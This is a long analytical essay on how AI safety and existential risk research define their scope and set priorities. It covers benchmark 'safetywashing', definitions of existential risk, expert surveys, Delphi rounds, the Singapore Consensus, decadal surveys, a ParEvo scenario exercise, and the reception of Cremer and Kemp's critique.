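The fourth step is weaker. It depends on people in a wide field choosing projects purely on merit, which no definition can ensure. It also leaves out work done outside the field. Bias researchers with their own conferences and funders still prevent harm, whatever their work is called. The step is most persuasive where the label itself brings money or influence, as when a government consults only "AI safety" experts about a new law.

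### Diluted priorities and relabelled work

Some people worry that a wide definition would draw money and attention away from work on catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that this work would lose only its automatic priority. They say it should still come first if it prevents more harm than the alternatives, although they suspect it won't.

This reply requires a way to compare harms, and the field's standard tests don't help much. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, using a definition of AI safety about as wide as Harding and Kirk-Giannini's. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. In 79% of the benchmarks, the main result was a pass or fail rate, so an insult and a recipe for a weapon could each count as one failure.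 Coverage was also narrow despite the wide definition, since 81% tested only for risks that researchers already knew well. Until the field has better ways to compare harms, a funder that adopts the wide definition should decide in advance how much to spend on rare but extreme dangers.

The other worry is that researchers will relabel ordinary work as safety research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how easily this could happen. They combined 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, into a single score for each model. They weighted the tests using principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores on which the models differ most. They then measured how closely the models' ranking on this combined score matched their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means that the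 more capable model always did better on the safety test, and −100% means that it always did worse. They treated correlations below 40% as low.

| Safety test | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Calibration, measured by the Brier score | 95.5% |
| Questions designed to fool older models (ANLI) | 81.5% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Calibration, measured by root mean square error | 20.1% |
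| Resisting "jailbreak" prompts written by people | −31.4% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The two results for calibration show how the problem arises. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a strong model is 90% sure of every answer and right 90% of the time, while a weak model is 60% sure and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The strong model scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the weak one scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Lower scores are better, so the strong model looks safer although it is no better calibrated.

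Ren and colleagues describe three ways ordinary work gets a safety label: a well-known safety team publishes it, a company wants good publicity, or a researcher wants a safety grant. They don't count how often each happens, so their results show that relabelling is easy, but not that it is common.

One proposal defines AI safety as a set of research goals that can be empirically separated from general improvements in ability. Some people want to exclude bias research from the field, but it qualifies under this rule because scores on bias tests had low correlations with ability. Much of the work on training models to give answers that people prefer does not qualify. The rule can also exclude problems that larger models will eventually solve, even though those problems can hurt people in the meantime.

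The figures describe chat models from 2024 or earlier. Newer research covers AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, and the link between ability and safety seems weaker for them. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites early evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) concludes that agents' ability and safety improve together only partly, and that training aimed at safety reduces their weaknesses much more than greater ability alone would. A company would find it harder to use tests like these to present a more powerful model as a safer one. A panel could repeat Ren and colleagues' calculation with current models before accepting any test as evidence of safety.

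A funder can combine the two approaches. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition depends on what a project aims to do, and any applicant can claim the right aim. The funder could accept applications from everyone who has that aim, then ask each what their project would improve that a larger model would not improve anyway.

### What counts as an existential risk

Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, so it depends on what humanity could become. In 2013 he tied that potential to "technological maturity", roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve. The philosopher Toby Ord later defined existential risk as a threat to humanity's long-term potential, but left open what that potential is. Simpler definitions count only human extinction, or set a minimum number of deaths. For global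 catastrophic risk, Cremer and Kemp mention a threshold of 10% of the world's population, which is now more than 800 million people.

| Outcome | Lost potential (Bostrom) | Human extinction | At least 10% of people die |
|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technology stops advancing, but people live well for a billion years | Yes | No | No |
| Humans gradually give way to happier "posthuman" successors | No | Yes | No, if the change kills nobody |
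| A war kills a third of humanity, and civilisation recovers | No | No | Yes |
| A cruel world government lasts for ever | Yes | No | Only if it kills enough people |
| A famine kills 100 million people, and civilisation recovers | No | No | No |

Cremer and Kemp think that few people would put the comfortable billion years in the same class as extinction. A defender of Bostrom could reply that two outcomes can belong to one class without being equally bad. But funders and governments use the class to decide what to prevent, and many of them would not spend money to prevent a peaceful, stable world. The other two definitions leave out the permanent tyranny, which almost everyone would want to avoid. The famine shows how arbitrary a threshold can be.

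Ord leaves "potential" undefined and proposes that humanity should first make itself safe and then take time for a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. But Cremer and Kemp point out that nobody can identify threats to that potential without already having some idea of it. A transhumanist, for example, sees slower technological progress as a danger, while other people see more danger in speeding it up. The definitions also don't specify how large a loss must be, or how likely it must be to last, so two careful researchers could use the same definition and list different risks.

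Cremer and Kemp therefore propose to divide the subject into four:

- Extinction ethics asks whether human extinction would be bad, and why.
- Existential ethics asks which forms of society are good or bad, now and in the distant future.
- The study of catastrophic risk looks for the causes of global catastrophes and estimates how likely they are.
- The study of extinction risk does the same for human extinction, including catastrophes that could lead to it.

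The main advantage is that people with different values can share estimates. A volcanologist who cares only about people alive today and one who cares mostly about the far future can agree on how often large eruptions happen. Clearer terms would also prevent some mistakes. Journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction, although his figure also covers other outcomes.

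The separation can't be complete, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that risk analysis always involves some values. Even counting deaths is a choice about what matters. The permanent tyranny fits neither kind of risk study unless someone explains why it is catastrophic. Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with futures that most moral views would reject, which seems workable. A funder choosing between preventing extinction and preventing smaller disasters needs an ethical view, however good the estimates are.

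Any definition that depends on permanence is also hard to apply in advance. The war in the table is one that civilisation recovers from, but nobody could know that beforehand. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone understands societies well enough to tell in advance which global catastrophes would be existential. Researchers who want to prevent existential catastrophes therefore have a reason to study other global catastrophes too.

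Jehn and colleagues argue for the term "global catastrophic risk" on practical grounds, because searching for it returns fewer irrelevant papers than searching for "existential risk". They say it commonly means the death of a significant fraction of humanity or a significant loss of wellbeing worldwide. That would include the tyranny and perhaps the famine, but "significant" is as vague as "drastic". Easier searching is a good reason to use the term in titles and abstracts, but it has little bearing on what the field should try to prevent.

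"Extinction risk" and "global catastrophic risk", with a stated threshold, are probably the best terms for estimates. "Existential risk" can remain as the name of the field, but authors who use it to mean lost potential should explain what kind of future they have in mind.

### A narrow core, a wide tent or overlapping communities

A field with a narrow core has clear priorities, and its members can judge one another's work by common standards. But they may miss useful knowledge from outside. Someone who studies how AI could help a government hold power forever would benefit from existing research on misinformation and elections, but may never read it if the field's courses and conferences leave it out. A narrow field can also exclude its critics by saying their work belongs to a different field.

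A broad definition of the field brings in more methods and allies, but it also requires reviewers to compare very different kinds of harm and makes the field's label less informative. If "AI safety" covers everything from biased hiring to human extinction, a company can announce that it has doubled its safety research without doing anything about the danger a particular reader is worried about.

Overlapping communities keep their own standards but share some members, meetings and publications. The risk is that too few people connect them. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined this using 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Classified by keyword, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics and 609 were mixed. Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of co-author links were between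 researchers in the same community.

That figure probably exaggerates the divide. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' links and 68.2% of ethics authors' links stayed within their own side. The three percentages are exactly consistent if every author belongs to one of two groups. But 51% of the authors with at least two papers were mixed, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have left these people out of the calculation or assigned each to a side.

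The evidence that a few people connect the two communities is also weaker than it looks. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this reliance on a few people comes from how AI researchers collaborate in general. It is easier to trust the more modest finding that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five co-author links of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

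Overlap also creates a risk that each community will assume the other is handling a problem. Kyle's letter named programmes that would deal with bias after the institute stopped focusing on it, but this works only if someone checks that they do. Communities that divide the work should list the subjects each covers and look for anything missing from both lists.

For AI safety and existential risk research, overlapping communities are probably the best choice, because a field doesn't need the same boundary for every decision. A field can vary its boundary openly and give its reasons, unlike Tyndall, who changed his description of science to suit his opponent. A funder whose donors want to prevent engineered pandemics can keep its grants narrow. An introductory course can be much wider, since a week on algorithmic bias takes up little of the course and may show students methods they would not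 otherwise encounter. Journal editors can choose reviewers by the methods a paper uses, whatever field its author claims. A government that asks for advice on "AI safety" should state which harms it means and invite people who study each of them.

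## Choosing research priorities and exploring the field's possible futures

Even after a field has settled its boundaries, it has more worthwhile projects than it has the money or people to pursue. The grant committees that choose between them often don't publish their reasons. A panel can make the choice more open by asking many experts and recording their answers. The table lists four established ways to do this, roughly in order of cost.

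| Method | Who takes part | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert ranking | Tens to hundreds of specialists, who answer once, online | An average score for each topic | Few people score each topic, and many of them work on it |
| Horizon scan | About 20 to 40 people from different backgrounds | A short list of emerging issues | The issues are familiar ones with new names, or nobody follows them up |
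| Delphi method | About 10 to 50 experts, over two to four rounds | A range of estimates, with reasons | People move towards the average without learning anything |
| Decadal survey | Hundreds of people, over two years or more | A ranked programme for the next ten years | The top project costs far more than planned and squeezes out the rest |

### Expert ranking

In an expert ranking, organisers list topics, define the scores, ask specialists to rate the ones they know, and average the answers. Future Earth, an international research network, asked scientists to rank global risks by likelihood and impact. Its *Our Approaches* reports that more than 200 people from 52 countries replied, and that the organisers wanted a range of views rather than a representative sample.

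*Expert Survey*, by Joe O'Brien and seven colleagues, applied the method to AI. They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 topics, mostly taken from recent reviews, and revised the list after talking to about 15 experts. Between December 2024 and March 2025 they invited 515 researchers to take part, and 53 did. Each respondent picked the areas they knew and marked their agreement, from 1 to 5, with two statements about each topic:

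- Importance: solving the topic's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or over $10 billion in economic impact.
- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

Multiplying the two averages gives a topic's "promise", which can't exceed 25. The table shows some of the results, with the number of people who rated each topic in brackets.

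| Topic | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 | 1 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 | 2 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 | 4 |
| Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 | 6 |
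| Controlling access to a model's internal parameters | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 | 44 |
| Theory of how training finds good solutions | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 | 76 |

The survey's main strength is its precise definitions, because a funder with $10 million knows exactly what the experts were asked. But these definitions put slow or expensive work at a disadvantage. Access control ranked 44th despite its high importance, so O'Brien and colleagues listed such topics separately for funders who can spend more or wait longer.

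The order at the top is fragile because only three people rated the importance of the winning topic. If a fourth person had given it a 3, its importance score would have dropped to 4.5 and its promise score to 19.1, moving it from first to joint fourth. The broader pattern is safer to rely on, with tests and monitoring scoring well and mathematical theory scoring badly.

O'Brien and colleagues left 29 of the 105 topics out of the ranking because fewer than three people had rated each of them. The omitted topics include every one under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability. Too few people who work on these topics replied, and the organisers had recruited mainly through the papers they cited as examples of each topic. A topic's absence from the ranking therefore doesn't mean that experts gave it a low score.

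Multiplying averages can also mislead. Suppose one expert gives a topic 5 for importance and 1 for tractability, and another gives it 1 for importance and 5 for tractability. Each expert's scores multiply to 5, so neither finds the topic promising. But both averages are 3, so the topic gets a promise score of 9. A panel can avoid this by multiplying each person's two scores before averaging across people. It should also ask specialists in neighbouring subjects to rate each topic, since people who have spent years on a problem rarely rate it as unimportant.

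### Horizon scans

A ranking covers only the topics that its organisers thought of. O'Brien and colleagues' respondents suggested 16 research directions that were not on the list, even after all the consultation. A horizon scan starts from that problem and searches systematically for emerging issues that a field has overlooked. Conservation biologists led by William Sutherland, at Cambridge, have run one every year since 2009, in roughly these steps:

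1. Each participant asks colleagues for ideas and submits a few issues, with a short summary of each.
2. Everyone scores the full list in private, for how new each issue is and how much it could matter.
3. The organisers keep the highest-scoring issues and ask people who did not propose them to check the evidence.
4. The participants meet, discuss each remaining issue and score it again in private. The top issues, usually about 15, make up the published list.

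Sutherland is also the last of 29 authors on *A Horizon Scan of Global Catastrophic Risks* (Dal Prá and colleagues, 2024), which took a very broad view and listed 15 catastrophes that might reach a global scale. Sepasspour's 2023 literature review found eight hazards that researchers commonly include, such as nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI. The scan's authors include Cremer, Kemp and Jehn, along with people who study climate tipping points and the collapse of past societies, and this mix probably helps to explain the longer list. The forum post *a list of lists of large catastrophes* collects several such lists and notes that groups with different backgrounds sometimes focus on different events.

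A longer list of topics helps a funder spot gaps, but not decide what to pay for first. Scoring for novelty makes that decision harder, because nuclear war is not new and would score low in a scan however much funding it deserves. A panel should therefore add the scan's results to a ranking and score them alongside the established topics.

Scans are also easy to judge by their successes alone. The first conservation scan included microplastic pollution, which later became a large research subject. But biologists were already studying it by then, and anyone who makes 15 suggestions a year will sometimes be right. Testing a scan's predictive skill requires checking every issue on the list after five or ten years, along with those that narrowly missed it.

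### Delphi rounds

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts give estimates and reasons without knowing who else is taking part, which prevents them from deferring to the most prominent person in the group. A facilitator sends everyone a summary, usually the middle estimate, the spread and the main arguments, and the experts revise their answers. This repeats for a set number of rounds or until the answers stop changing.

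*Expert Survey* had a single round, and two of its topics show what a second round could add. Evaluation methods (how to design sound tests of AI models) and datacentre security both averaged 4.14 for importance. But the variance, which measures how widely scores spread around their average, was 0.44 for evaluation methods and 2.14 for datacentre security. Because every score is a whole number from 1 to 5, readers can work out what people must have answered.

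| Topic | Scores that fit the published figures | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods, 14 people | Four 5s, eight 4s, two 3s | 4.14 | 0.44 |
| Datacentre security, 7 people | Five 5s, two 2s | 4.14 | 2.14 |
| The same, the only other possibility | Four 5s, two 4s, one 1 | 4.14 | 2.14 |

Nobody denied that evaluation methods matter, but one or two of the seven people who rated datacentre security denied that it was important. The published figures are consistent with either one firm sceptic or two milder ones. A panel should publish the individual scores, which would take no more space.

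Suppose the answers were five 5s and two 2s, and a panel asks the same seven people again. One person who answered 2 had thought only about a company's commercial losses, and switches to 5 after reading that a thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards. The average rises to 4.57 and the variance falls to 1.29. A second round is most useful for correcting misunderstandings like this one.

The other sceptic believes that theft adds little danger because anyone can download a model that is almost as good. This is a disagreement about facts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts downloadable models 3 to 12 months behind the best ones, so whether the sceptic is right depends on how much harm a thief could do with that lead. Another round of scoring won't settle that, so the sceptic should keep the score of 2 and explain it.

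Suppose instead that both sceptics see a row of 5s and raise their scores to 4 because they don't want to stand out. The average becomes 4.71 and the variance 0.24. Datacentre security now scores higher than evaluation methods on both importance and agreement, although nobody has learned anything. To guard against this, the facilitator can ask for a reason with every change and publish the first-round scores next to the final ones. The facilitator can also stop once answers are stable, even if people still disagree, because the minority will eventually give in if the rounds continue until everyone agrees.

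More rounds can't correct an error that everyone shares or bring in people who were never invited. They also can't resolve a difference in values, such as how much weight to give future generations, though they can reveal that the dispute is about values.

When respondents still disagree after the second round, the average may describe a position that hardly any of them hold. O'Brien and colleagues' respondents disagreed most about building AI systems whose safety can be proved mathematically. Twelve people rated the topic's importance, with an average of 3.92 and a variance of 2.63, and it ranked 45th. A funder who went by the average would pass it over. It may be better to fund a small project that tests the assumption the two sides disagree about, and then ask them again.

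### The Singapore Consensus

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) began as a draft by an eight-person committee, which included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and two members from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The draft drew on the *International AI Safety Report* and more than a dozen existing frameworks, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. More than 100 people from 11 countries then commented in writing and at a meeting in Singapore on 26 April 2025, and the organisers revised the text several times. They do not describe using votes or scores to reach agreement.

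The document sorts technical research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It also identifies "areas of mutual interest", where rivals lose little by sharing results, and compares this sharing to Boeing and Airbus exchanging safety information. People from competing companies and from both China and the United States contributed, though not on behalf of their employers. Few other lists of AI safety priorities have such a wide range of contributors.

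But the method hides disagreement. If someone objects to a sentence, the writers can soften it until the objection goes away, and the published text won't show that anyone objected. Participants who made no comment may have agreed or been busy. The topics also aren't ranked, so a funder who can afford only two of them has to look elsewhere for help choosing. Asking participants to score the topics privately would have taken little extra time and shown which ones they cared about.

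The organisers repeated the process in May 2026, with a committee of 14. They promoted societal resilience from a subsection of the control chapter to a fourth main area, because misuse and malfunctions had increased despite efforts to prevent them. The 2026 edition also says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that the main obstacle to tackling sexual abuse images is getting companies to adopt tools that researchers already have. More research may not be the best use of extra funding for problems like these, which a list covering only research would not show.

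The Singapore documents and *Expert Survey* all favour better tests for dangerous abilities. Their agreement is some evidence that these tests should be a priority, but weaker evidence than if the two groups had worked separately. The 2025 draft and the survey's list of topics relied on some of the same reviews, and at least two of the people whom O'Brien and colleagues thank for feedback also took part in the 2025 meeting.

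### Decadal surveys

American astronomers have ranked their large projects about once a decade since the 1960s, through a survey run by the National Academies. The government agencies that pay for telescopes commission the survey. Astronomers submit hundreds of short papers, specialist panels review them, outside engineers estimate costs, and a steering committee ranks the large projects. The latest survey, *Pathways to Discovery in Astronomy and Astrophysics for the 2020s* (2021), ranked first among large space missions a telescope that could look for signs of life on planets around other stars. It was estimated to cost $11 billion, and NASA has since begun planning it.

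The surveys' main mistakes have been about cost. In 2001 astronomers gave top priority to the mission that became the James Webb Space Telescope and estimated its cost at about $1 billion. It had cost around $10 billion by its launch in December 2021, and took money that could have paid for other missions. Organisers of the 2010 survey responded by adding independent estimates of cost and technical risk.

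This method suits astronomy unusually well because the field depends on a few huge projects that are of no use half-built, and the small number of agencies that fund them ask for advice in advance. Most existential risk research is funded by small grants from donors who have not committed to following anyone's ranking. A ten-year plan for AI safety would also be out of date long before it ended. The method makes sense mainly for expensive resources that many researchers would share, such as a secure facility where outsiders can test dangerous models.

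### Whether priority lists change funding or research

The evidence is best for decadal surveys, because NASA built the Webb telescope and still plans missions around later rankings. But a survey partly records what influential astronomers already wanted, and the agencies might have funded some of it anyway.

There is very little evidence about the effects of the cheaper methods. *Expert Survey* mentions plenty of funding, but all of it came before the results. For example, Open Philanthropy's $40 million call for proposals, which covered several of the same topics, closed in April 2025, a month before the survey came out. The organisers of the Singapore meetings hope to inform research funding, but report no resulting grants. According to their 2026 edition, investment in AI's capabilities still outpaces safety efforts. Nobody seems to have traced the effects of Dal Prá and colleagues' scan.

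A panel could run a simple test of its own influence by comparing topics just above and just below the cut-off for its list. In *Expert Survey*, research on controlling untrusted models and research on transparency between AI agents both scored 4.00 and 4.25 on the two questions, but only the first appears in the published list of the 15 most promising topics. The list was supposed to contain only topics that averaged at least 4 on both questions, yet it omitted the transparency topic, which met that rule, and included two topics that did not. If topics just inside the list attract much more money over the next few years than similar ones just outside it, the list probably had an effect. The result would be rough because only a handful of topics are near the cut-off, but counting grants to the listed topics alone would be even less informative, since popular topics attract money with or without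 a list.

### How existential risk researchers imagined their own future

All of these methods help a field choose what to work on, but they don't address what may happen to the field in the meantime. A programme of advice to governments, for example, is a poor choice if governments stop listening or if the field splits into factions that contradict one another in public. In 2022 a group of existential risk researchers explored such possibilities by writing stories about their own field. In *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk*, Beard, Cooke and colleagues (2023) believe that this was the first time the community had used on itself the methods it often recommends to others.

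The group used ParEvo, a web tool designed by Rick Davies, an evaluation consultant in Cambridge. It works in a cycle:

1. Write. A facilitator provides the opening of a story, and each participant adds a short passage about what happens next. Nobody can see who wrote what.
2. Choose. Everyone reads all the new passages and picks the one they would most like to continue.
3. Extend. Each person adds a new passage to the one they picked, and the group returns to step 2.

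The story branches where several people choose the same passage, and a storyline ends when nobody chooses its passage. After the last round, participants judge the surviving storylines. Davies based the design on evolution, in which variation and selection alternate.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk ran two of these exercises. In the first, 11 experts met in late 2021 to explore how the risks of biotechnology research might be managed or mismanaged over the following four years (CEDIL, *The collaborative exploration of alternative futures*, 2022). SJ Beard facilitated the second, in May 2022, on the future of existential risk research itself. *ParEvo* (Davies, Hobson and colleagues, 2023) compares the two.

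| | Biotechnology research | Existential risk research |
|---|---|---|
| Participants per round | 6 to 11 | 9 to 10 |
| Rounds | 8 | 8 |
| Passages written | 80 | 77 |
| Surviving storylines | 11 | 9 |
| Abandoned storylines | 20 | 25 |
| First-round passages with a surviving storyline | 4 | 2 |

### How the group nearly lost its variety

After the fourth round of the 2022 exercise, so many storylines had died out that Beard feared all the remaining ones would soon trace back to a single opening passage. Beard considered giving participants firmer instructions but decided against it. The remaining stories then diverged on their own, although by the end they traced back to only two of the first-round passages.

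Chance alone would produce much the same result, even if the group's members did not think alike. Suppose that ten people each pick one of ten passages at random in every round. The chance that nobody picks a given passage is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Over the seven rounds in which passages can be abandoned, about 24 storylines (7 × 10 × 0.35) would die out, and the group abandoned 25. By the same reasoning, about four of the ten opening passages would still have descendants after round four, and two or three after round eight. Geneticists call this effect drift, and see it in small populations where no gene has an advantage.

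Davies and colleagues suggest that the 2022 group searched slightly more widely than the biotechnology group, because it abandoned 25 storylines and the biotechnology group abandoned 20. Random choice could easily produce that gap. Because storylines can also survive by chance, their survival is weak evidence that participants found them important. A facilitator who wants to keep more of the opening ideas can recruit more people or run fewer rounds.

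Featuring individual researchers as agents of change seemed to help a passage survive. Of the 17 passages that did so, 12 led to a surviving storyline, compared with 14 of the other 51 (excluding the last round). People who have chosen a research career may enjoy stories in which researchers make the difference. But the facilitators had labelled 35 themes, and among that many, one or two would probably stand out by chance.

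### Conflicting judgements and missing catastrophes

At the end, each participant named the surviving storylines they considered most and least likely, and most and least desirable. All nine storylines were named by someone, and four received directly opposite verdicts. Three of these conflicts were about likelihood, with one participant naming the storyline as most likely and another as least likely. In the biotechnology exercise, three storylines received opposite verdicts, and two of those conflicts were about desirability.

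The difference matters for anyone who wants to act on the stories. Davies (2024) says ParEvo is partly meant to prompt people to consider how they would respond to possible futures. For that purpose, Davies and colleagues suggest preventing futures that are bad and likely, watching for signs of those that are bad but unlikely, and helping along those that are good but unlikely. A group that can't agree on which bad futures are likely doesn't know whether to spend money on preventing them or just keep watch. The 2022 group discussed its differences but ran short of time. A later panel could judge how likely the contested storylines are in two Delphi rounds, with members giving reasons.

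Six participants were also surprised that the stories, which totaled about 11,500 words, contained no major catastrophe. Two were surprised that nuclear weapons were used in a story and that so little followed. Three had not expected so much attention to a few existential risk research communities.

### Lessons from the exercise

Beard and colleagues conclude from the exercise that the field needs ways to resolve conflicts, should plan for how its research might interact with an actual catastrophe, and should think harder about what it wants to achieve and how to tell whether it is making progress.

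The advice about catastrophes has the clearest support because the participants themselves noticed the gap. It also raises practical questions that a research centre could answer in an afternoon, such as who would advise a government in the first week of a severe pandemic and which projects would stop to free up their time.

The case for conflict resolution comes from the stories, in which conflict and reconciliation were a main theme. They reflect members' fears and are not predictions, but a fear that several people share is a reason to agree on a mediator before anyone knows whose side the mediator's decisions will favour.

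Measuring progress is the hardest of the three, because years without a catastrophe are such weak evidence of it. The stories could help. For each future that participants called desirable, a panel could ask them what an outsider could observe two years along the way, such as a government adopting a particular safeguard. Three participants thought that the most important difference between the storylines was whether the field's influence was global or only local. A panel could measure that reach by recording which governments and agencies use the field's work, and for what decisions.

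All of these lessons are based on ten participants, most of them early-career researchers on a visitor programme at the Cambridge centre, following a conference the centre had hosted. They wrote anonymously but met every day, so they may have influenced one another between rounds. Their surroundings also seem to have shaped the stories. When software sorted the stories' words into three groups that tended to occur together, "Cambridge" headed one of them. A similar exercise among AI company staff in San Francisco, or disaster officials in Manila, would probably have produced different characters and fears.

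The people who evaluated the exercise were also involved in it. Davies designed the tool and the centre paid him for technical advice, while Beard ran the exercise and led the report on it. They disclose these roles and publish results unflattering to the method, including the near loss of variety. But they report no follow-up on whether anyone later changed a plan because of the stories.

The exercise is therefore a good source of questions but a poor guide to what the whole field expects. A panel could get more from it by running the same opening with several groups in different countries and keeping them apart until the end. If four out of five groups write about a split between funders and critics, the panel has a much better reason to prepare for one than if only one group does, because a single group's result may come from drift or the mood of a particular week.

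## Inviting criticism and answering it

People who write stories about their own field's future will probably leave out dangers none of them has considered, so a panel also needs to hear from critics who can explain why they think the field is wrong. The forms their criticism can take differ in who picks the question and whether anyone has to answer. The table compares six cases from existential risk research, AI safety and effective altruism.

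| Form of criticism | Who picked the question | Who had to answer | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider critique | Two researchers in the field | Nobody | Funders said in public that they would not punish critics, but there is little sign of wider reform |
| Methods audit | Researchers in the field | Nobody | The field reprinted it, and its editors credit it with influence |
| Outside ethnography | Academics outside the field | Nobody | Little visible reply |
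| Historical comparison | Researchers at a government institute | Nobody | A researcher whose work it criticised replied, and experiments tested one of its objections |
| Paid contest | The entrants, within the organisers' rules | Nobody | Judges awarded prizes, but the effects are hard to trace |
| Adversarial collaboration | Both sides together | Both sides | Forecasts hardly moved, but the reasons for the disagreement became clearer |

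### An insider critique of existential risk research

Cremer and Kemp worked at the field's two best-known centres, in Oxford and Cambridge, when they posted *Democratising Risk* in December 2021. Their main target was the "techno-utopian approach", their term for a combination of total utilitarianism, transhumanism and strong longtermism. Strong longtermism holds that in some situations people ought to choose whatever is expected to be best for the far future. Besides their proposals on definitions, they criticised the field's values, methods and proposed remedies.

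Cremer and Kemp argue that very few people hold all three of these views. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and only some consequentialists are total utilitarians. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unpopular view can be correct, but they object to a small group relying on one such view when it advises governments about risks that everyone will bear.

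On methods, they complain that researchers ask whether a single hazard could kill everyone instead of asking how much it adds to the overall danger. For example, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet may look fairly safe on its own. But if a nuclear war stopped the spraying, the warming it had masked would arrive quickly, on top of the war.

They also object to expected value calculations that use enormous future populations. Bostrom considered a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people will come to exist. Reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, would then save 0.01 × 10⁵⁴ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³² expected lives. Replacing 10⁵⁴ with 10 billion in this calculation gives a trillionth of a life, so the answer depends almost entirely on a population figure that nobody can check.

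Cremer and Kemp's warning about remedies focuses on Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention could make the destruction of civilisation very likely by default. Bostrom described constant surveillance of everyone, through wearable cameras and microphones, as one way to survive such an invention. Cremer and Kemp reply that governments have often used frightening threats to gain emergency powers and then kept them. They want assemblies of ordinary citizens to judge the field's policy proposals. The evidence for this proposal is indirect, coming from a theoretical model of group problem-solving, the record of democratic countries, and assemblies on subjects such as climate change.

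In 2021 they said that the techno-utopian approach was especially likely to recommend harmful responses. In the summary they added to the 2024 book version, they claimed more broadly that existential risk studies as a whole "currently poses a high level of 'response risk'". The field had become more varied by then, so the broader claim needs more evidence than the original one.

### How the field received it

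Cremer and Kemp described the paper's reception in a forum post. They had written 28 versions and consulted more than 20 reviewers, choosing about half because they expected them to disagree. They reported losing friends, collaborators and mentors. They said some senior scholars had tried to prevent publication, largely for fear of offending funders. Other people thanked them in private but did not want to be named.

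Several funders replied under the post. Will MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, offered to help find money for critical work. Another commenter wrote that whoever had warned the pair about funders did not speak for Open Philanthropy. The original account could still be accurate, because the senior scholars may have feared a punishment that no funder intended, and the effect on a young critic would have been much the same. But the post doesn't identify the scholars or describe what they did to prevent publication, so outsiders can't judge how serious the pressure was.

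Readers also disagreed with the paper itself:

- One said that it asserted more than it argued and ignored obvious replies. It called the case for "differential technological development" unclear without setting that case out. The idea is to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones.
- Others thought it unfair to Bostrom, who proposed surveillance only for a world in which the hypothesis is true, and who discussed at length how such a system could go wrong.
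- Another found it hard to see how rival countries would all give up a powerful technology without the kind of global governance that the paper warns against.

Cremer and Kemp answered that their paper was meant to list open problems, and that nobody expects other papers in the field to rebut every objection. This is a weak defence on differential development, where a paragraph would have been enough to answer the objections. Both sides have a point about Bostrom. The paper mentions only in passing the condition he attached to his proposal. But he published the proposal in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, so he could expect some readers to apply it to the real world.

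The forum post ended with a long list of reforms, such as breaking up large funders and protecting whistleblowers. One reader asked how anyone would break up a private foundation, and who "we" referred to. Cremer returned to the subject in *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. Around the same time, *If EA community building could be net negative, what follows* noted how little public discussion there had been of adopting Cremer's proposals. *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* (2023) criticized funders for supporting few, if any, deep critiques.

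Existential risk research shows some signs of change. In *From distant catastrophe to present action*, the description of a 2026 conference panel, Bland, Sundaram and Avin repeat the criticism that the field relies on narrow ethical assumptions and report recent moves to open it up. All three work at Cambridge, where Kemp also worked, so this is poor evidence that people elsewhere have changed their minds.

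### An audit of probability estimates

The quality of the field's probability estimates is a narrower question, which makes it easier to check systematically. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods*, collected 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They graded the methods behind the claims from "very low" to "high" on four criteria:

- Rigour: does the method make good use of the little evidence there is?
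- Uncertainty: does it show how unsure the estimate is?
- Accessibility: can a small research group use it?
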